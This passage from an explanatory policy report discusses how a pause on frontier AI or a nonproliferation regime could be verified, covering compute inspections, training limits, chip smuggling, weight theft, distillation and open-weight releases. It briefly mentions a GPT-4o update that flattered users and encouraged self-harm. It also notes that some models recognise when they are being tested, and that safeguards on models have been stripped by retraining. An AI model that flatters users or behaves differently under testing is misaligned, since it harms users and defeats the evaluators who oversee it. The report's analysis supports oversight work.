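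| Network taps | Devices record samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power and heat, and separate computers rerun samples of declared work | Methods of analysis are incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready to set up, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready to set up, with uncertain effectiveness |
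| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices. Funding was also small. They list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on one family of tamper-resistant devices, and $2 million to $10 million expected from a broader programme in 2025.

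Inspectors could test whether a declared training run took place as described by rerunning samples of it. The developer would save the model's weights at regular intervals and record the code and data used in each interval. Inspectors would then choose intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved weights and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 1% of the intervals, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of exposing at least one, however long the run was.

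Real checks would be less conclusive because repeated runs may match only approximately, and a developer might be able to forge records that pass the comparison without doing the declared work. Researchers are still developing the additional tests that inspectors would need to detect such forgeries.

Rerunning declared work also cannot reveal a job that is missing from the records. To find one, inspectors would estimate the total work from measurements such as power use and compare it with the declarations. They would look for chips that drew more power than the declared jobs needed, or for jobs that seemed to run unnecessarily slowly. A violator could try to hide a job within the margin of error of these estimates. If inspectors could account for the work of a 100,000-chip site only to within 5%, the unexplained remainder would equal the output of 5,000 chips, which is enough to reach 10²⁴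 FLOP in 2.3 days.

Security features inside the chips could be much more precise. One, secure boot, ensures that a chip runs only approved system software, which could then log every job. A related feature lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other the data. The UK AI Security Institute has used this feature in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

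But a state that wanted to cheat would have physical control of its chips, and researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after production, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues expect that mechanisms robust enough for this purpose would take two to five years to develop.

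Early in a pause, then, catching a secret project would depend heavily on people reporting it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. A secret project of that size would have many potential informants. A government could reduce the risk of exposure by using a small, closely watched team, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the work.

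### How the training limit affects the difficulty of checking

Other proposals set training limits as high as 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the draft agreement. The table shows how much easier a higher limit would be to verify, under the same assumptions as before. The middle column gives the size of cluster that would take two years to reach the limit. The last column gives the time a violator would need to reach it if they could hide the equivalent of 5,000 H100s within the margin of error at a declared site.

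| Training limit (FLOP) | H100s that would reach it in two years | Time for 5,000 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 16 | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁵ | 160 | 23 days |
| 10²⁶ | 1,600 | 7.7 months |
| 10²⁷ | 16,000 | 6.4 years |

With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could ignore clusters of up to about 16,000 H100s and still have two years to notice a violation. Hidden sites become hard to detect only below that size. Rough measurements would also be enough at declared sites. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would need to find clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard and account for nearly all the work done at large ones.

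The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are better suited to the higher limits. They aim to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months, and 2,000 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in two months. Under the draft agreement, inspectors would therefore have to detect violations at least ten times smaller. The agreement's resident inspectors and restrictions on cables might make some of these smaller violations detectable, but nobody has tested this.

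But a higher limit permits more dangerous models, because developers could train with several times as much compute as most of today's largest models and also use every improvement in algorithms. The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, it would have to drop from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ in 6.3 years, and inspectors would then face the harder task of enforcing a lower limit anyway.

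### Why a pause would also have to restrict research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research to prevent gains in training efficiency from undermining the training limit. If efficiency tripled each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years, and 16 H100s could train it in nine days.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A comparable discovery during a pause could make the training limit too high before inspectors learned of it. An approach to AI that needed few specialised chips would weaken the agreement even more, because the agreement relies on monitoring those chips.

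The draft therefore restricts work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Researchers could still develop medical tools, self-driving vehicles and other specialised systems. The boundary would be hard to draw, since a technique developed for a medical model may also improve a general one. A research office would decide doubtful cases and could monitor some work instead of banning it.

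Baker and colleagues consider it "likely unviable" to prevent a particular capability indefinitely. They think verification would mainly help governments use the adaptation buffer to prepare defences. Restrictions on chip production and on the most compute-intensive experiments could give governments more time.

### Which research inspectors could observe

Much important AI research needs very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers produced about half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. These experiments would fall below both the 16-chip limit and the 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold in the draft agreement, and no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size.

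Turning such ideas into a better frontier model is easier to observe. Many methods that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale. A developer with a secret method would want to test it on the big monitored clusters, where inspectors could review the training code for unfamiliar techniques. The inspectors would miss the original discovery but could stop the developer from using it on most of the world's chips. A developer with a large enough secret data centre could avoid the review.

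*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible measures, 12 of them for organisations that declare themselves to the authorities. AI tools could screen all their code for forbidden work and show inspectors only the suspicious parts. Resident auditors could watch daily operations, and researchers could register their plans in advance. Registration would prevent accidental violations and make it harder for researchers to claim that deliberate ones were accidental. These checks still need work, because inspectors must be sure that the organisation has submitted all its code and that nobody can trick the screening tool.

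Changes to training data are harder to judge. Even if inspectors could prove which data went into a model, they would still need a rule to decide when better data counts as forbidden research. They could instead test finished models for unexplained improvements, but some models recognise when they are being tested. A suspicious result would justify further investigation but would not prove a violation.

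Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most promising sources on covert projects. The people who matter probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to follow many of them. Paying whistleblowers could help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

A ban would also work without catching every violator, because most researchers and investors obey the law. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* offers an informal guess that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, then at 10% effort, a threefold reduction in the compute needed for a given capability would take ten years instead of one. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers could concentrate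 on the most promising ideas.

The guess also assumes that people do most of the research, as much of the draft agreement did. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI systems will do a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

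Inspectors would then also have to monitor what existing models do, for example with automated filters that check prompts and outputs for forbidden research. This monitoring would be reliable only if it covered almost every cluster that could run such a model. Governments could also allow only approved models to run on monitored chips, but developers cannot yet reliably remove a model's ability to do AI research or prove that it lacks that ability.

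### Which checks also serve nonproliferation

Inspectors enforcing a pause mainly ask whether a forbidden training run took place, while those enforcing nonproliferation ask who has a copy of a dangerous model and who is using it. Some checks help with both tasks, but the most elaborate ones mainly help enforce a pause.

| Check | Value for a pause | Value for nonproliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and tracking of new chips | Show which sites need inspection | Reveal transfers to forbidden owners |
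| Security for model weights | Prevents thieves from training a model further or using it for research | Keeps the capability from outsiders |
| Training limits and reruns of declared training | Reveal forbidden runs | Little, since leading developers may keep training |
| Estimates of total computing at a site | Reveal large undeclared runs | Too coarse to detect one copy of a model |
| Filters on prompts and outputs | Detect AI systems doing forbidden research | Detect misuse by customers |

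The 16-chip limit suits enforcing a pause better than preventing the spread of capabilities. The draft agreement would leave a cluster of sixteen H100s unmonitored because it is too slow for a forbidden training run, but that cluster can run a one-terabyte model. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and aim only to prevent large changes to them.

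Most of the six layers would miss small-scale use. A person running one copy of a model needs few accomplices, so whistleblowers and interviews are unlikely to help, and the computing would fall within the sensors' margin of error. Chip security and network taps might do better. A developer could encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them, which would make a stolen file useless on other hardware, but only if the encryption was in place before the theft.

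Nonproliferation aimed at a rival state's large data centres is more like a pause. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how foreign customers used their chips, governments might replace some blanket export bans with rules against particular uses. The exporting country would then need the same declarations, sensors and reruns as inspectors checking a pause.

A pause also depends on nonproliferation once existing models can do AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists protecting weights, algorithms and training data among its measures, because a covert project that obtained them would start much closer to the frontier. Protecting them would delay such a project but would not show that it had stopped.

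### The objection that AI leaves nothing to inspect

Koonin (2026), a former US under secretary for science, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that inspectors cannot control AI development the way they control nuclear materials. Koonin points out that enrichment plants and reactors give off signs that inspectors can detect, while AI training uses commercial chips and published methods. From outside, a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather. Anyone with a credit card can rent computing power, and people can copy a trained model's weights in seconds.

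Koonin is right that outside observation cannot show what chips are doing. Baker and colleagues accept this, so they propose access to the chips, code and data, which Koonin does not consider in detail. Renting chips would not avoid these checks, because the cloud company's data centre would be a monitored site under the draft agreement.

Koonin also writes that a bedroom can serve as a laboratory. This is a serious problem for small experiments and for running existing models, but it is less true of training a large model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the data, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). Eight H100s would take 25 years to complete the run. Better algorithms would shorten that time, so preventing large training runs in such places depends on limiting research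 as well as chips.

Koonin also argues that an agreement might restrain the wrong countries, because outsiders could see whether democracies kept their promises while closed states could cheat in secret. Technical checks would reduce this inequality because they do not depend on a free press or independent courts. But the methods that governments could use soonest rely on staff who are willing to talk, which is more dangerous in an authoritarian state. Scher and colleagues would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, but this helps only those who can get out. Koonin's objection is therefore strongest against a pause that begins before the technical checks are ready.

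Koonin also expects voters to demand the medical and economic benefits of better AI, which would make a long pause politically unsustainable. The draft agreement would preserve some of those benefits by allowing existing models and specialised systems. People would still go without whatever benefits more capable general models could provide, and political opposition would grow the longer the pause lasted.

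Koonin recommends three alternatives to a broad treaty: stronger defences, transparency rules for domestic companies, and narrow agreements against uses such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons. The case for restraint is clearer for such uses, but compliance may be harder to check. Baker and colleagues note that small models may often suffice for narrow applications, and training a small model leaves less evidence than a frontier training run. Koonin's best example, screening orders for synthetic DNA, avoids this difficulty because it checks a physical product instead of the AI.

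### The cost to secrecy and sovereignty

Access to a data centre could expose its owner's model weights, algorithms and customer data. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors run sensitive checks on a separate "trusted cluster". The inspectors would supply and secure the chips, while the inspected country would guard the building and control what left it. The cluster could take in large amounts of data but release only a short result, such as whether a run complied.

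Monitoring devices create a similar problem, since one side could hide spying or sabotage equipment in them. The countries could agree on a simple public design, scan the devices and take apart a random sample. Installing them would still be a major undertaking because the most precise measurements might need one device for each of millions of chips. Fewer devices would be cheaper but would leave a larger margin of error. In Gan's model, costs of this kind determine how long an agreement can last.

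Some devices could also disable chips used to break the rules. This would make enforcement faster, but governments might fear that a rival could shut down their data centres in a crisis. Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger, although a violator's ally could then delay the approval.

Military and intelligence agencies are likely to resist inspection most strongly. The draft agreement would allow more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at their sites. But a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do it at one of these sites, and other members might consider the exception unfair.

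Checks on research would intrude on individuals as well as states. Inspectors might interview researchers, monitor their work computers and search their homes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Automated screening that refers only suspicious findings to a person would limit the intrusion, but researchers would have to trust the authorities that decide what counts as suspicious.

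## What attempts to stop the spread of chips and models have achieved

No government has enforced a pause on frontier AI, so most of the checks that a pause would need exist only as proposals or prototypes. Nonproliferation measures are already in use. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, and leading developers try to stop rivals and criminals from stealing or copying their models. Chips and capabilities have spread anyway, and in the largest smuggling cases nearly a year or more passed before prosecutors brought charges.

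### What the United States restricts

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the chip controls, which have loosened at times as well as tightened. In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The government lifted that restriction in July, and China then limited H20 imports. Washington now allows sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress is close to banning sales of Blackwell chips, the next generation, for at least 18 months. The ban is one of three chip-export bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill.

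Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal until November 2026. A new rule now covers the largest arrangements. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

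The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds together the chips at sites networked to work as one. A Chinese company could perhaps stay below the threshold by renting fewer chips from each of several unconnected operators, but it would then be harder to use them for one large training run.

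Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt.

The same rule abolished the export-control category for model weights. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025 as part of a worldwide licensing scheme, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. American export controls on AI therefore deal mainly with chips and access to chips, and leave control of the models to their developers.

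### How many chips reached China anyway

The allegations of almost 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents cover only cases that became public. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the true total by the end of 2025 was 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, which would mean that smuggling increased China's supply by about half. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing capacity would be smuggled.

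Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. One starts with the allegations in indictments and news investigations. Epoch AI discounted them for false or exaggerated claims and for chips that may never have arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of smuggled chips, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If, for example, 150,000 of the alleged chips reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and just under 190,000 at 80%.

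The other method starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them openly. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell, between about 200 and 12,000 a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median estimate of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The two methods share some cases, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

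The dealer method builds on work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. But sellers can exaggerate, and two dealers may advertise the same chips.

Two cases account for about 89% of the capacity in Epoch AI's list of allegations. One concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer, and the other Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Epoch AI treated them as separate in April 2026 because the companies appeared to have different suppliers. But in December, American prosecutors alleged that the Super Micro defendants had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. If some of the same chips appear in both cases, Epoch AI has counted them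 twice.

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the average price in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap does not prove smuggling, because customs figures also differ for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods that pass through a third country. But it suggests large-scale smuggling through Malaysia alone, which makes the lowest estimates of total smuggling less likely.

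### How the smuggling came to light

BIS usually gets its evidence from trade and licensing records, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own admissions and inspections abroad, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Gathering this evidence is difficult because a chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026), Nvidia grew rich without knowing where its chips went.

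In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which sent most of them on to China. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British think tank BISI, reports that US authorities arrested Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw on 19 March 2026. Servers worth about $510 million had reached China in April and May 2025, some ten months earlier. *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) reports that the new indictment added another defendant, Shuwei Shao, in December, nine months after Liaw's arrest.

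The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports the allegation that the conspirators also deceived American inspectors by showing them replica servers after sending the real ones to China. Inspectors who only count servers can miss this kind of fraud. They would be much harder to fool if they chose machines at random and ran a test program on them.

The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could find servers equivalent to only about 86,000 processors at its sites. Prosecutors set out Megaspeed's alleged role in a public indictment about two years after the investigation began.

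These intervals overstate how long officials were unaware, because prosecutors need time to build a case. BIS stopped Super Micro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that American authorities had also been [hiding location trackers] in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. Even so, a large share of the chips was gone by the time officials acted.

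A similar delay in detection would do more damage under a pause, because a violator with a large hidden site could finish a forbidden training run in that time. Late detection matters less for export controls, because each smuggled shipment adds only a little to a rival's capacity and stopping the next one still helps.

Researchers outside government can also find smuggled chips, often through evidence about the buyers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace three likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Such records are informative because buyers in China have little reason to hide. But they reveal the chips only after the chips have reached a country where American officials cannot seize them.

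The penalties may be too small to deter smugglers who expect to escape notice. Fortune (2026) reported nearly $420 million in BIS penalties and forfeitures for illegal semiconductor exports to China over twelve months. Applied Materials accounted for $252 million of this, twice the value of the chipmaking equipment it had shipped. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their normal price, a gross profit of 50% to 100%. If a smuggler had a 25% chance of paying a penalty of twice the goods' value, the average penalty would be 50% of that value, which would cancel only the smallest of these profits. Prison sentences add to the deterrent for people within reach of American courts.

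### Whether chips can report where they are

Congress may soon require exporters to verify where their chips are. The Chip Security Act is among the measures under negotiation for the defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the government a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. This could be periodic audits at the buyer's site or a technical check of the chip's location. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a cheater could prepare for them.

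CSET's researchers compared five ways to check for diverted chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and a form of geolocation based on signal delays met all four standards. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this form of geolocation did.

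The signal method works because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen could not answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, in less than 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up.

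The chip must also prove its identity, usually with a secret key in its hardware. If a smuggler extracted the key, a device left behind in Malaysia could use it to reply in the chip's place. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. Officials would notice that it had stopped replying, but they would not know where it had gone. Even an accurate reply shows only that the chip is in an approved country, and a customer in China may still be using it remotely.

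In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia, a member of the association, had said in technical discussions that it could implement them. Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Location checks therefore look closer to practical use than they did in 2025, when Barnett and colleagues put them in their lowest category of readiness. However, an enforcement tool would have to withstand tampering, unlike a tool that honest customers run voluntarily.

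### Stolen weights

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Chip smuggling produces shipments, invoices and missing inventory, while copying a file produces at most a record of unusual network traffic, which a skilled intruder may erase. The number of known thefts is therefore a poor guide to how many have occurred.

The best-known leak of model weights came to light because someone published them. A spy agency or a criminal group would have kept them secret. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later a copy appeared on a public forum. Meta could see at once that it had lost control of the model, but it could do nothing about the copies.

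Theft by an insider can go unnoticed for more than a year. In May 2022, Google engineer Linwei Ding began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputing systems to a personal account. Google began investigating about nineteen months later, in December 2023, and an American jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The files were designs and software rather than model weights, but an insider with access to weights could use the same method.

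Stealing weights also saves far more than smuggling chips does, because the thief skips the months of training. Copying a one-terabyte file over a fast office connection of one gigabit a second takes about two and a quarter hours. Developers can limit how fast data leaves their networks. At one megabit a second, the same transfer would take about three months, giving security staff more time to notice it.

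### Distillation

A company that cannot steal a model may still distil it by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. The stronger model's developer can see every request, but many of those used for distillation look like ordinary use.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy software developer could easily produce, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details and coordinated requests. Closing the accounts could not recover the answers they had already collected.

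On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, September 2026). The legal position is less clear than for smuggled chips. Distillation is a common technique and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

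Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. Each side has an interest in its answer, since the American view supports further restrictions and the Chinese view credits Chinese engineers.

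Counting suspicious requests cannot show how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation, because some answers are much more useful for training than others. A better test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the disputed answers and one without, but only the Chinese developers could run it. The dispute matters for policy because blocking distillation would widen the gap considerably if the American official is right, but only slightly if most of the progress comes from the companies' own research.

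### Open release and the length of the lag

Open release is the easiest of these channels to observe because the developer announces it. It is legal in most cases and violates nonproliferation rules only where a government has adopted rules that cover it. Its effect depends on how far the best open-weight models are behind the closed ones.

The newest estimates put open-weight models three to seven months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) uses general benchmark scores from the company Artificial Analysis and puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity skills. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, which Commey cites, also concerns cybersecurity.

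Older figures were higher. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 range of 5 to 22 months, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites 6 to 12 months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Several tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| Studies cited by Casper and colleagues | General capabilities | 6 to 12 months |
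| UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmarks | About 3 months |

The two latest figures differ partly because they measure different skills. Developers everywhere tune their models for well-known general benchmarks, and distillation may pass on the ability to answer self-contained questions more easily than the ability to carry out a long attack on a computer network. This explanation is plausible, but neither figure is a test of it.

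The lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by one day every day until a new open-weight model appears, then shrinks suddenly. A single release can cut it from six months to three. Epoch AI and Raschka published their estimates seven weeks apart, so timing could account for some of the difference.

Raschka compares open models with closed ones that the public can use. If a developer tests a model for two months before releasing it, or first offers it only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, the published lag leaves out that time. Defences can be prepared during that time too, but only by people who already know about the capability.

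A lag of six to seven months is the better guide for a government worried about hacking, while general benchmarks are more relevant to a rival's overall progress. Neither gives a good estimate for biological weapons, because the relevant capability may not follow either trend. The older studies also used different measures, so the table does not show exactly how fast the lag has shrunk.

### What can be undone

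Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users now download more than 3 million times a month. Removing the official copy would make the model harder to find, but people could keep using the copies they already had.

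Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of text models modified this way. Licences provide little protection. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

How soon a breach becomes visible and whether anyone can reverse it are therefore separate questions.

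| Breach | How it comes to light | Known delay | What officials or developers can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip smuggling | Trade records, inspections, tips, dealers' listings | Ten months to two years before charges | Stop further shipments, but not recover chips in China |
| Unlicensed remote use of chips | The data centre's customer records | No public cases under the new rule | Cut off the customer |
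| Theft of weights | Publication, network records, investigation of staff | A week in one leak, possibly never | Prevent the next theft |
| Distillation | Patterns across many accounts | Sometimes while it is happening | Close the accounts, but not recover the answers |
| Open release | The developer announces it | None | Very little |
| Forbidden training run | Inspections, informants, intelligence | Untested | Stop the run if they find it in time |

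Remote use is the easiest breach to reverse, which gives governments a reason to prefer renting chips to rivals over selling them. Ending a customer's access cuts off the computing at once, although the customer can keep any model already trained there. The November rule gives up some of this control by restricting large rentals. It may push Chinese companies towards domestic chips that American officials cannot see or switch off.

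Smuggled chips, such as H100s from 2023, contribute less to frontier training runs each year as newer chips replace them, even if nobody recovers them. A published model remains just as useful to an attacker. Irreversible leaks are therefore a greater problem for preventing the spread of a fixed level of capability than for enforcing a pause on frontier AI.

Before releasing a model, developers can offer it through their own servers and watch for dangerous uses while they can still withdraw it. They can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less harmful knowledge to recover from the model. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and one method took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. But another attempt, on gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering is also poorly suited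 to preventing hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

### Delay against displacement

Supporters of these controls argue that they slow the spread of AI capabilities even though some chips and models get through. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, so it can run fewer copies of a model and gains less from it, even if the model matches the best American one on benchmarks. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, write that sales of H200 chips help Chinese companies make up for a shortage of computing in the short term, which implies that the shortage affects them. They add that the sales do not appear to have weakened China's effort to make its own chips.

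American controls only partly explain the shortage. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so this stock nearly equals Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025. If Beijing admitted the H200s, China's supply would rise by more than a quarter.

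The short lag of Chinese models is evidence against the controls, but it is hard to interpret. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite the restrictions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind American models on general benchmarks. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have matched or overtaken American ones, or they might have been in much the same position because methods and distillation mattered more than chips. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and the evidence does not support an estimate of how many months the controls gained.

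In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions can make AI more dangerous by moving its use out of sight. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of them offer the chips that AI needs. For most other countries, downloading a model is one of the few ways to build AI services they control. If governments cut off this access without offering an alternative, Gomes expects demand to move to smugglers, unofficial copies and foreign providers that Western regulators don't oversee.

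Gomes's evidence for this is indirect. One example is a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which shows buyers evading a control on chips. Another is a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools, which shows workers ignoring company rules. Neither example measures what happens when a developer withholds a model's weights.

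The comparison with open release is also less favourable to Gomes than it first seems. Developers already cannot monitor someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. Withholding the weights reduces visibility only if it drives people away from services that keep records, and increases it if they use the developer's monitored service instead. Which effect is larger depends on whether an equally good model is available elsewhere, and with a lag of three to seven months, one will be available soon.

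Gomes makes a stronger point about modified models. In 2023, researchers used OpenAI's own service for customising models to remove the safeguards from one of its closed models, with as few as ten training examples and for less than $0.20. Keeping weights private does not protect a model whose developer lets customers retrain it. However, the developer of a closed model can inspect the training examples, test the result and close the service, none of which is possible once the weights are public.

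Instead of withholding models, Gomes proposes releasing them widely and building controls into chips to record training runs and limit unapproved work. These controls would help with large jobs in data centres that use new chips, but would do little about the millions of chips that companies have already bought or about small models that run on an ordinary computer. Gomes partly acknowledges this by listing older hardware among the unsolved problems.

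A more practical compromise in the same paper is to restrict access while offering subsidised use of monitored cloud services. Hospitals, universities and poorer countries would then have less reason to look for unofficial copies, leaving investigators a smaller group to examine. Determined attackers would remain outside the system. The arrangement would also last only until another developer published an equivalent model, and Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely release a model that another considers too dangerous.

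## How many developers and states must comply

A restriction is easier to organise when fewer parties have to comply. A frontier pause must cover everyone who could train a more advanced model while it lasts, currently a few companies in two countries. Capability nonproliferation requires everyone who holds a dangerous model to keep it secure, and more parties will hold such models as they become cheaper to develop.

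### The developers a pause must cover

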